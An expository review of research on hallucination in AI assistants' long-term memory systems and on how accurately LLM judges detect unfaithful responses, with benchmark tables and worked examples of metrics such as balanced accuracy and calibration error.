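Chen and colleagues built *HaluMem*, first released in November 2025, to score the stages separately. They used language models to help invent 20 users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and to turn those histories into conversations with an assistant. Because the histories came first, the researchers know which facts a memory system should store or update. *HaluMem* lists 14,948 of these facts and includes 3,467 questions. Eight annotators checked material from 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of it correct. The Medium version averages about 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user. The Long version adds unrelated questions and maths problems to the same histories and averages about a million.

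After each session, a GPT-4o judge compares the system's notes with the list and grades any questions attached to that session. Recall is the share of listed facts that the system stored. Note accuracy measures how well the conversation supports what the system stored, with partial credit for notes that are partly right. For updates and answers, the judge chooses mainly between correct, hallucinated and omitted. These are the results on the Medium version for five commercial or open-source systems, in percent:

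| System | Recall | Note accuracy | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Zep | not available | not available | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

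All five systems hallucinated fewer than 2% of updates, but mostly because they missed so many. Memobase got 5.2% of updates right and hallucinated 0.55%, so about one in ten of the updates it made was false. Several of the researchers helped create MemOS, the top system, which is a reason to look for results from other groups.

A system can also do well on some of these measures by storing very little. The conversations contain distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, such as calling a friend Mark instead of Joseph. Mem0 ignored 56.8% of the distractors on the Medium version and 87.7% on the Long version, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AtomMem, a system whose notes were the most accurate in the paper's comparison but missed most of the useful facts.

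Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extracting and updating facts carry through to the answers. The systems that stored more tended to answer better, but they differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how many wrong answers resulted from errors in what was stored.

### Newer results on the same test

Later systems extract facts much more reliably, but their answers have improved less. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.1% correct answers on Medium and 70.8% on Long. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour in separate stores. The system recalled 90.5% of the listed facts on HaluMem, and its search returned the needed facts about 90% of the time, but only 59.5% of its answers were correct.

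Part of that gap may come from using GPT-4.1-mini to write the answers, since it is weaker than the GPT-4o used for the original results. Note accuracy also depends on the model. Ha and colleagues reported 89.5%, but when they repeated the test with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, it was 74.5%. That is still higher than every system in the original comparison, but the lead shrinks from about 28 points to about 13. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the models and judges match.

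Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, tested answering more directly by putting HaluMem's own list of true facts in the prompt. This removes any extraction error. They used 1,438 questions about eight users from the Long version, with Qwen3.5-9B as the answering model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For comparison, they tested a retrieval system modelled on MemOS, and a model that they had fine-tuned on the facts and that saw no notes at all. The percentages of correct answers were:

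| Type of question | True facts in prompt | Retrieved notes | Fine-tuned, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 74.3 | 33.8 | 9.0 |
| A question with a false premise | 77.3 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| A fact that has changed | 57.4 | 26.6 | 3.2 |
| Several facts combined | 40.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Advice based on a preference | 34.4 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| Something the user never mentioned | 77.0 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
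| All questions | 64.0 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Perfect extraction doesn't guarantee good answers, since 36% of answers failed even when the model was given the true facts. Some of those failures may reflect strict grading, because the judge gave no partial credit and a question asking for advice can have several reasonable answers. Another of the paper's training methods scored 44.1% on the advice questions without any notes, so a model of this size can score higher than 34.4%. A larger model might also do better.

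The fine-tuned model answered only 9.0% of the single-fact questions correctly but did very well on questions about things the user never mentioned, where the right response is to decline. A model that declines nearly every question would show the same pattern, so the score for not inventing facts means little without the score for recalling them.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

*EvalMem* (2026) runs three checks on each question to find what caused a particular error, which average scores for each stage don't show. One check searches the store for the needed fact, another examines the retrieved notes, and the last gives the answering model the correct evidence to see whether it can answer. Across seven memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, retrieval faults contributed to wrong answers on 22.1% of questions, storage faults on 7.7%, and answering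 faults on 6.5%.

HaluMem has no separate score for retrieval. Chen and colleagues left it out because searching a store rarely involves generating text, so it rarely introduces made-up facts. That's reasonable for finding where false statements begin, but a search that returns an outdated note can still lead the model to misstate the user's situation.

This kind of tracing also depends on a thorough search of the store. A simple search in *EvalMem* missed 29.8% of the stored facts, and each miss could make a retrieval fault look like an extraction fault. A more persistent search cut the misses to 4.4%. Wrong answer keys can also mislead the tracer, because it then looks for a fault behind a correct answer. *LazyMem* (2026) found errors in the keys for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions and excluded those questions before tracing faults. *EvalMem* also counts faults only when the final answer is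 wrong, so it does not cover correct answers that rest on a distorted note.

Ha and colleagues trace false statements to their source more specifically. They had GPT-5.2 examine 300 wrong answers from existing systems. If the conversation contained the right answer, GPT-5.2 looked for it first in the retrieved notes, then in the whole store, and finally in the conversation. A right answer that is in the store but not in the retrieved notes, for example, points to a retrieval fault.

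If the conversation never contained an answer, the model should have declined, and the judge instead traces what it made up:

1. Could the answer have come from an entry in the store? If so, did the system invent that entry or infer too much from something the user said?
2. If not, could it have come from the retrieved notes?
3. If neither explains it, the model produced the answer while responding, for instance by naming a popular book as the user's favourite.

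Suppose a user says "I've been stressed at work lately" and the system stores "User has anxiety disorder". Ha and colleagues class this as an unjustified inference because the user said something related. If a user never mentions a job and the system records one at Google, the entry is an invention. The distinction is useful to developers. They might fix unjustified inferences by telling the extractor not to draw conclusions, while inventions suggest that the extractor is writing notes without any evidence.

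The judge traced 97.7% of the made-up answers to the writing of the store. The order of its questions probably inflates this figure, because it checks the store first. Retrieved notes come from the store, so an answer prompted by a retrieved note can also be traced to a stored entry. The judge's instructions also let it count any entry that could plausibly be the source, even an accurate one. For example, if the store correctly records that a user exercises regularly and the model turns this into a blood type, the judge could attribute the error to the store. People agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but this doesn't show whether the questions were in the right order.

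For questions that the conversation did answer, the judge attributed 63.8% of errors to retrieval. This figure doesn't have the same problem, and it fits the *EvalMem* result.

### Faithful to the store or to the user

If an assistant has stored "User has anxiety disorder" and later tells the user "you have an anxiety disorder", its answer matches its notes but not what the user said. A judge that sees only the notes would pass the answer, while one that sees the conversation should fail it. Comparing answers with the notes is the right way to test whether the model reads them properly, but the judge needs the conversation to test whether the assistant as a whole misremembers its users.

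A grader also has to decide which point in the conversation to check an answer against. "The harbour reopens on 12 March" agrees with the user's first message about Lindby but not with the later correction. A judge that accepts support from anywhere in the history would pass this outdated answer.

HaluMem's judge of answers compares each answer with a reference answer and the "key memory points" needed to reach it, without seeing the conversation. Both come from the researchers' record of what the user said. The judge's instructions allow extra information that neither changes the conclusion nor contradicts those points. If the key points give only Lindby's reopening date, an assistant that answers "14 March, after the strike" could pass even though the user had described a fire. *Mnemon* (2026) describes the same benchmark's grader as counting any details beyond the reference as hallucination,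 which is stricter than the published instructions, so anyone comparing HaluMem scores needs to know which rule the grader applied.

A judge can't always read the whole conversation. *MemStrata* (2026) used source-aware grading, in which the judge also sees the source conversation, for its other tests. But histories of about 1.5 million tokens were too long for the judge to read, so there it graded against reference answers alone. A grader could instead give the judge only the sessions where the user mentioned the fact, including any later corrections. That would catch the strike at Lindby without requiring the judge to read the rest.

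### False memories and facts used out of place

Users misremember too. Someone who told an assistant about a fire in March might ask in June how they had coped with the strike. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 200 questions of this kind by taking real details from long conversations and changing them into plausible false ones. A language model scored each response from 0, for fully accepting the false memory, to 100, for fully resisting it. They tested each model without any memory and then with four memory systems:

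| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

Every memory system lowered the score, even though access to the user's history should help a model notice the mistake. Missing facts don't seem to be the main reason. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9% on ordinary questions about the same kind of conversations but only 23.4 on the false memories. The cause may be that related notes make the false version look familiar, though the experiment doesn't test this.

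OP-Bench's low scores contrast with the results on HaluMem's false-premise questions, which even the retrieval system in the test by Fang and colleagues answered correctly 58.6% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in their models, wording and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. OP-Bench's figures are also averages on a graded scale, not the share of responses that resisted.

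Going along with the user is sometimes right. If the user says "it was a strike, I was mistaken about the fire", the assistant should accept the correction and update the stored fact. Hu and colleagues know that their suggested memories are false because they wrote them. In a real conversation, a grader may be unable to tell a false memory from a correction unless the user makes it clear.

OP-Bench also tests whether assistants bring up stored facts where they don't belong. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. On 318 questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory and between 38.0 and 77.6 with it. On 100 "baiting" questions, which resemble the user's interests but aren't about them, its score fell from 99.6 to between 36.6 and 59.0. The scores without memory are nearly perfect because the model had no stored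 facts to bring up.

Many of these failures are needless remarks rather than misapplied facts. An answer about HTTPS that mentions the user's cooking may be annoying, but it doesn't draw a false conclusion from the stored fact. In a clear example of misapplication from Ha and colleagues, the store contains a note that the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. An assistant that recommends ibuprofen to the user because it worked for the friend has applied a true fact to the wrong person. OP-Bench's irrelevance score doesn't distinguish this error from a needless remark.

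Hu and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by having the model check whether its notes were relevant, or by condensing the notes. The methods that raised OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20%, often lowered accuracy by up to 8.5% on questions that required the notes.

### When hearsay becomes fact

A note can keep the user's main claim and still misstate what the user said. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a user tells an assistant that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The assistant's memory system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026", and a later step uses the note to give Alice access she shouldn't have. Kwon calls this "factwashing" and doesn't count it as hallucination, because the note preserves the claim itself. But the note records a rumour as fact, so it is wrong about what the user said even if Alice really was promoted.

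Kwon's tool looks for this mainly with word lists. If the source contains a phrase such as "might" or "someone said" and the note has no equivalent, the tool flags it. It also checks for other losses, including dropped negations, conditions and dates. On 44 notes written by real extraction software, Kwon compared the tool with two judge models. A person had marked 20 of the notes as likely to mislead a later reader, and the judges received the same question. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

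| Method | Misleading notes caught, of 20 | Acceptable notes flagged, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-list tool | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 10 | 1 |

Haiku missed 14 of the 20. Its explanations show that it approved notes because they preserved the "core fact" or the "key information". It checked whether Alice's promotion was still in the note, but not whether the note still presented it as a rumour. HaluMem's judge could make the same mistake when it grades stored notes, because its instructions call for particular attention to negation, quantities, time and subjects, but not to who made a claim or how sure they were.

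The judge did much better when the uncertainty was obvious. On 46 examples that Kwon had written with unusual phrasing to defeat the word lists, Haiku caught 92% of the bad notes and the tool caught 58%. The judge can recognise expressions of doubt that the tool misses because they aren't on its lists, but it may not treat their loss as important.

These tests are small and cover one rubric and two models. A judge told to check the source and certainty of each claim might do better. The labels are also uncertain. When Kwon's labeller labelled 40 notes from a separate set of business emails a second time, only 28 of the new labels matched the old ones.

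Factwashing was less common in that email set than in conversations that researchers had deliberately filled with hearsay. Only 2 of the 29 bad notes from the emails had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim, compared with 11 of 20 from the conversations. The other 27 bad notes from the emails were wrong, invented or inferred, such as a note that two people worked together in logistics when the email had only asked them about a logistics report. Kwon also ran the current version of Mem0 on ten rumours. It stored eight notes, and the tool flagged five. In one of them, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" became a definite promotion with an invented date.

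Kwon also gave a model the narrower task of reading one sentence, deciding whether it expresses doubt or credits someone else, and quoting the words that show it. On sentences that other researchers had labelled, the model found 79% of the hedged ones, compared with 62% for the word list. It found 60% of the attributed ones, compared with 45% for the word list. But the model didn't catch more bad notes. When Kwon let it flag real notes that the word lists had passed, it raised three new flags, all of them wrong.

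## How closely judge models match human labels

Kwon's two judge models rarely flagged an acceptable note, but they missed at least half of the misleading ones. Other judges catch nearly every fault but also flag many sound responses. Researchers often report a judge's agreement with human labels as a single score, which can be the same for both kinds of judge.

### Equal scores, opposite errors

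In October 2026, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* compared five decision models, which return only a label and a probability, with gpt-6-sol, a generative judge from OpenAI. Each judge read responses from the RAGTruth test set along with their sources, and decided whether each response made any claim that its source contradicted or couldn't reasonably support. Human annotators had marked a fault in 943 of the 2,675 responses.

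A judge's false-negative rate is the share of hallucinated responses it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean responses it flags. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-negative rate + false-positive rate) / 2

Guessing scores 50%, and so does flagging everything. The results, with costs worked out from the paper's totals, were:

| Judge | Hallucinated responses passed | Clean responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 responses |
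|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (Perplexity) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.03 |
| gpt-6-sol (OpenAI) | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4.10 |
| jev (TypeSafe) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41% | 7% | 75.8% | $0.07 |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 60% | 3% | 68.2% | $0.41 |
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 2% | 70% | 64.0% | $0.16 |

The top three models are practically tied, but their errors differ greatly. About 500 of gpt-6-sol's 1,390 flags were false alarms, compared with 55 of pplx's 700. But gpt-6-sol missed 56 hallucinated responses, while pplx missed 297. A hospital that wants to find every changed dose would do better with gpt-6-sol and a person to review its flags. A company whose software automatically withholds flagged answers might prefer pplx.

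pplx has higher plain accuracy than the judge it ties with, 87% to 79%, but only because this test set has more clean responses than hallucinated ones. Part of the difference between the judges may also come from how often each gives a hallucination probability above 0.5, the threshold above which the researchers counted a response as flagged. A developer could lower the threshold for pplx to catch more hallucinations, but this would also raise more false alarms.

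A "false alarm" here is a response that the judge model flagged but the original annotators passed. Yu and colleagues later marked faults in 676 test responses that those annotators had passed, so many of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real faults. Since pplx flagged only about 55 of the responses labelled clean, it must have passed more than 600 of those 676. By the newer labels, it would miss over half of all hallucinated responses. The newer labels may favour judge models somewhat, because the review started from a language model's objections. But *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two older sets of summaries, where reviewers who re-examined disputed cases often agreed with the judge models.

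### What the pooled score leaves out

In the same study, both judges caught more of the hallucinated responses in which annotators had marked more faults. pplx caught 96% of those with three or more marked spans but only 57% of those with one, while gpt-6-sol caught 99% and 91%. When all the marked faults were subtle, pplx caught 42% and gpt-6-sol 78%, though there were only 77 such responses. For a response that gets one supplied fact wrong and everything else right, the 57% is a better guide to pplx's performance than its overall 68.5%, because such a response has only one fault.

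pplx did much worse on responses from stronger models. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on responses from the Llama-2 models and from Mistral-7B, but 54% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is close to guessing. gpt-6-sol scored between 78% and 81% on all three groups. The OpenAI models made fewer mistakes, and theirs may also have been harder to spot. If so, pplx's pooled score says little about how it would do on responses from current models, which are much stronger than any of these.

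Raw agreement can obscure a judge's errors even more than balanced accuracy does. For a different task, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared two judge models with human annotators, who had approved 122 of 130 short texts. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 93.8% of the texts but recognised only one of the eight they had rejected. A judge that approved everything would have had the same agreement. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was about 56%, and its kappa was 0.18.

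### Whether a judge's confidence means anything

Sending a decision model's least certain verdicts to a person works best if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort n verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B by its size:

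ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and matches it in the second. The first bin holds 0.6 of the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Besides RAGTruth, the October study covered factual errors, self-contradictions and broken instructions. Averaged over all of these, the ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136 for four of the decision models, 0.157 for gpt-6-sol and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna. All six were overconfident on average. gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes, so having a person check only the verdicts below 90% confidence would miss most of its mistakes. The comparison between gpt-6-sol and the decision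 models isn't quite even, because gpt-6-sol writes down an estimate of its confidence, while the decision models return label probabilities directly.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), published a month later, found much better calibration. A newer version of jev had an ECE of 0.019, and the four generative judges ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. But the judges mostly chose the better of two responses, and few of those choices involved checking a source. In the October study, the choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%, which suggests that calibration depends heavily on the task. Good calibration on preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be well calibrated when it checks supplied facts.

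### Cascades and votes

In a cascade, one judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second judge. In the best cascade on RAGTruth, pplx judged every case and passed the 20% it was least confident about to jev. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, two points higher than gpt-6-sol's, at about 1.25% of the cost.

That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 20% share on the same responses they used for scoring. When they chose the share on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, the cascade scored 84.2%. It still beat pplx alone, but its lead over gpt-6-sol was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.2, so the two may be equally good. A majority vote among pplx, jev and d1 did worse than pplx alone, because the two weaker judges can outvote pplx even when its confidence is high.

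A cascade can also end with an expensive generative judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested an earlier version of jev on 3,000 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs the correct answer to each question with a hallucinated one. Working from the supplied evidence, jev scored within about two points of GPT-6 Astra. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments in a timing test across several tasks, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra.

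They tested escalation on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It is unknown whether the cascade would do as well at checking supplied facts, but the findings on how to set its confidence threshold from about 100 of a developer's own labelled examples probably do apply. Choosing the threshold that looked best on those examples had a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule, which accepted a threshold only if even a low estimate of the cascade's accuracy was acceptable, cut the risk to about 5%.

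Escalating a case to a second judge helps only if that judge is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the mistakes that two decision models made with the most confidence when scoring responses against rubrics. Cheaper generative judges repeated the mistake in more than 85% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. The overlap seems smaller on RAGTruth, where pplx and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of responses, largely because one tends to miss faults and the other to raise false alarms. A cascade from pplx to gpt-6-sol might therefore work well, but the October study tested only cascades of decision models.

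### Reasoning and rare false alarms

A generative judge is usually more accurate when it reasons in writing before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked whether this reasoning still helps when a developer can tolerate very few false alarms. For instance, if a system automatically rewrites flagged answers, a judge that flags 10% of good answers wastes a lot of time and computing power.

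They gave judges answers based on supplied documents, drawn from six datasets, and had each judge work with and without written reasoning. They then raised the threshold until the judge flagged no more than 1%, 3% or 5% of the faithful answers, and counted how many hallucinated answers it still caught. QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model, and Lynx-8B is a smaller model that its developers trained to detect hallucinations:

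| Judge | Accuracy | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 3% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 85.8% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 81.4% | 51.8% | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| Lynx-8B, reasoning | 83.0% | 35.4% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Lynx-8B, no reasoning | 71.9% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 59.0% |

Reasoning made both judges more accurate overall but lowered the share of hallucinations they caught at the strictest limit. The difference almost disappeared at a limit of 3%, and at 5% the judges caught slightly more with reasoning.

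The cause is that reasoning pushes a judge's scores towards 0 or 1, including when it is wrong. An invented example with 10 hallucinated and 100 clean responses shows why this matters:

| | Judge without reasoning | Judge with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 10 hallucinated responses | five at 0.9, three at 0.6, two at 0.3 | nine at 0.99, one at 0.01 |
| Scores of the 100 clean responses | ten at 0.6, ninety at 0.1 | four at 0.99, ninety-six at 0.01 |
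| Threshold of 0.5 | catches 8, with 10 false alarms | catches 9, with 4 false alarms |
| At most 1 false alarm | catches 5 | catches none |

With a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning judge is better in both respects. But it gives four clean responses a score of 0.99, so getting down to one false alarm requires a threshold above 0.99, which also discards all nine correct detections. The other judge's false alarms all score 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 removes them and keeps the five hallucinated responses that score 0.9. Real scores rarely tie like this, so in practice the reasoning judge still catches some hallucinations, but fewer.

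Chegini and colleagues traced this drift by stopping judges partway through their reasoning and measuring the probability at that point. In one example from a parallel test on unsafe content, a judge's probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of its reasoning. On average, the probability also rose in the cases that judges wrongly flagged, for both hallucination and safety.

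The effect of reasoning varies a lot between datasets. On the RAGTruth portion, Lynx-8B caught 30.6% of hallucinations at the 1% limit without reasoning and 6.9% with it. On questions about Covid, QwQ-32B improved from 26.6% without reasoning to 70.6% with it, because it already raised very few false alarms when reasoning. Averaging the scores from the two modes requires running the judge twice, but it gave 79.2% on the Covid questions and matched or beat the better mode on the other datasets.

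Results at a 1% false-alarm limit are also fragile, because 500 clean answers allow only five false alarms and a few odd scores can shift the threshold. The researchers set each threshold using the test answers, but a developer has to set it using past answers, and the false-alarm rate may not hold for new ones. Both judges are old, and the size of the effect may differ in current models.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

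While Chegini and colleagues changed how the judge works through a case, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge more information. The paper used FaithBench, which has human labels for ten summaries of each of 75 articles. FaithBench's creators chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so its summaries are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

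Small detectors that read a whole summary at once had balanced accuracies between 50.3% and 55.7%, barely better than guessing. Splitting the summaries into claims first helped some of them considerably. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, although its whole-summary score is unusually low because the articles were chosen partly for disagreements between it and other detectors. The best judge given general instructions was OpenAI's o3-mini, with 68.8%.

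Tamber and colleagues then showed o3-mini the other nine summaries of the same article, with the faults people had marked in them. This method, which they call FaithJudge, raised its balanced accuracy to 84.0%. It missed 74 of 396 hallucinated summaries and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. These figures leave out summaries whose faults people had labelled benign or questionable. When the researchers counted those as hallucinated, the method raised balanced accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6%.

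The errors FaithJudge catches can be small. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a news story describes the chemical paraxylene as "reportedly carcinogenic" and says a plant was originally planned for the city of Xiamen, until protests led officials to move it elsewhere. A summary of the story calls paraxylene carcinogenic and says the plant relocated from Xiamen. FaithJudge caught both changes. The first is the same kind of error the assistant made when it recorded the rumour about Alice's promotion as fact in its notes.

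The labelled examples could help the judge by showing which mistakes are likely with a particular article and how strict the annotators were. Only the information about strictness would be useful with a new supplied fact. Labelled responses that misreport the Lindby harbour fire as a strike would help a judge catch the same mistake in another response, but they would help little with a prompt about a clinic's opening hours.

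Tamber and colleagues don't report testing the judge with labelled examples from other articles, which would show how much of the gain carries over. Some of it probably would carry over, since the judges in *GRACE* did better when their instructions included a general list of error types. The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, where the judge was given up to five other labelled responses to the same prompt. They ranged from about 4 points for answers to questions (81.6% to 85.4%) to 10 points for business overviews (75.1% to 85.1%). The judge also has to be able to use the examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.9% without them and 60.8% with them.

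Until someone runs that test, the 84.0% applies only where labelled responses to the same source already exist. They often exist for a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, and they can exist for a company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions from one refund policy. An assistant whose users each supply their own dates and events has no such examples, so the 68.8% is the fairer starting point.

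### Picking the more faithful of two responses

Developers often want to know which of two versions of a system is better, rather than whether a single response is faithful. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on such comparisons. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, each pair with a source, and the judge must apply four criteria in order. The judge first checks whether either response refuses to answer, and whether that refusal is right. If neither refuses, the judge picks the more faithful response, breaking ties first by completeness and then by conciseness.

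A judge gets credit only if it picks the right response twice, with the order of the pair reversed the second time, so guessing scores 25%. The best judge was OpenAI's o1, with 55.3%. Its results by criterion were:

| Deciding criterion | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, when the source has the answer | 96.0% | not tested |
| Refusal, when it doesn't | 48.4% | not tested |
| Faithfulness | 84.4% | 59.2% |
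| Completeness | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 27.0% |

Conciseness lowers o1's overall score so much that the score is a poor measure of how well o1 recognises faithfulness. On the faithfulness pairs, o1 did well on questions but much worse on summaries. MiniCheck, a detector with seven billion parameters, scored about the same as o1 on questions (83.2%) and higher on summaries (70.4%).

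o1's weak result on questions that the source can't answer is more worrying. In those pairs, one response correctly declines and the other makes something up, and the judge often failed to pick the refusal consistently. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges are biased towards responses with more concrete content. A judge with that bias would tend to reward invented details about a supplied fact.

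The researchers also used GPT-4o to check, from six judges' explanations, whether their correct choices were based on the proper criterion. Counting only the choices that were lowered the judges' scores by about 20 points on average. Most of the drop came from completeness and conciseness, while the judges' reasons for choices about faithfulness were generally sound. The 20-point figure is an estimate because GPT-4o is itself a judge model.

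A jury of three judges seldom beat its best member here either, because the judges' agreement with one another was close to random. Tamber and colleagues had mixed results from combining judges' votes. On FaithBench, a jury of o3-mini and three other models scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. On RAGTruth summaries, a different jury of three models scored 88.0%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.9%.

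The order of the criteria can let a response that misuses a fact win. Suppose one response to the Lindby question wrongly says that the prompt doesn't give enough information, and the other says "No, a strike closed the harbour". Taken literally, the first criterion rules out the needless refusal, so the response with the wrong cause wins before the judge considers faithfulness. The benchmark never tests this case, since it pairs needless refusals only with good answers. A paired comparison also can't show how often a judge misses misuse, because the better of two responses may still misuse a fact.

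### From one kind of supplied fact to another

A judge's accuracy can differ sharply even between datasets that look alike. Tamber and colleagues found that the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% on summaries from RAGTruth and 55.7% on summaries from FaithBench. FaithBench is designed to be harder, but developers can't tell in advance which dataset their own data will resemble.

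Other studies found similar drops without choosing difficult cases. In *SimXAI* (2026), the judge decided whether a user's question depended on earlier turns in a conversation. It agreed with people about 90% of the time in conversations about the sentiment of a text, but 76.6% of the time in conversations about predicting heart rates. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from summaries in four benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with that person on up to 28.6% of the sentences in a benchmark, and Qwen3-32B on 10.0% to 14.3%, depending on the benchmark. Subramanian found that even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs, so a good score on short passages may not hold when the supplied fact is deep in a long contract.

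RAGTruth, FaithBench and ContextualJudgeBench mostly use news articles, web passages and business listings as sources, so they are little help in predicting how well a judge would check a date that a user mentioned three messages earlier, or how it would treat a model that openly corrects a false premise. Their overall scores also don't separate misremembering a fact from misapplying it. If only a few of the hallucinated responses in a test set misapply a fact, a judge could miss all of those few and still score above 80%.

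The remedy is to label some responses of the kind the judge will grade. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled responses to improve its judge's instructions and another 108 to test the judge. A random sample of 108 would often be too small. If 5% of responses misuse a fact, it would contain only five or six examples, and missing one would change the false-negative rate by nearly 20 points. The researchers therefore had a first version of the judge score the responses, then chose a balanced mix of high and low scores. With 50 hallucinated responses and a true false-negative rate of 20%, the estimate would still have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

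## Experiments that change what the judge sees

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how often the judge is wrong, but rarely why. To find a cause, researchers keep the response fixed, change something else the judge reads, such as the answer key or a note from an earlier reviewer, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Swapping the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow an answer key that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four public datasets, replaced the answer in each key with a different one, and had GPT-4o write a response to match each version. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped key replaces the tiger Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. The judges graded all four pairings of key and response:

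| Answer key | Response names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan (original) | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan (original) | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Shere Khan | incorrect |
| Bing Russell (swapped) | Bing Russell | correct |

The judges' task was to grade against the key they received, so they should have accepted "Bing Russell" whenever the key had it. The accuracy gap measures how much worse a judge does when the key changes:

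accuracy gap = accuracy with the original keys − accuracy with the swapped keys

A judge that follows any key equally well has a gap of zero. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges, and most of them had their largest gap on science questions when the replacement was a random answer from the same dataset. These are five of the judges, in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy, original keys | Accuracy, swapped keys | Answers matching the swapped key that it accepted | Original answers that it rejected under the swapped key |
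|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

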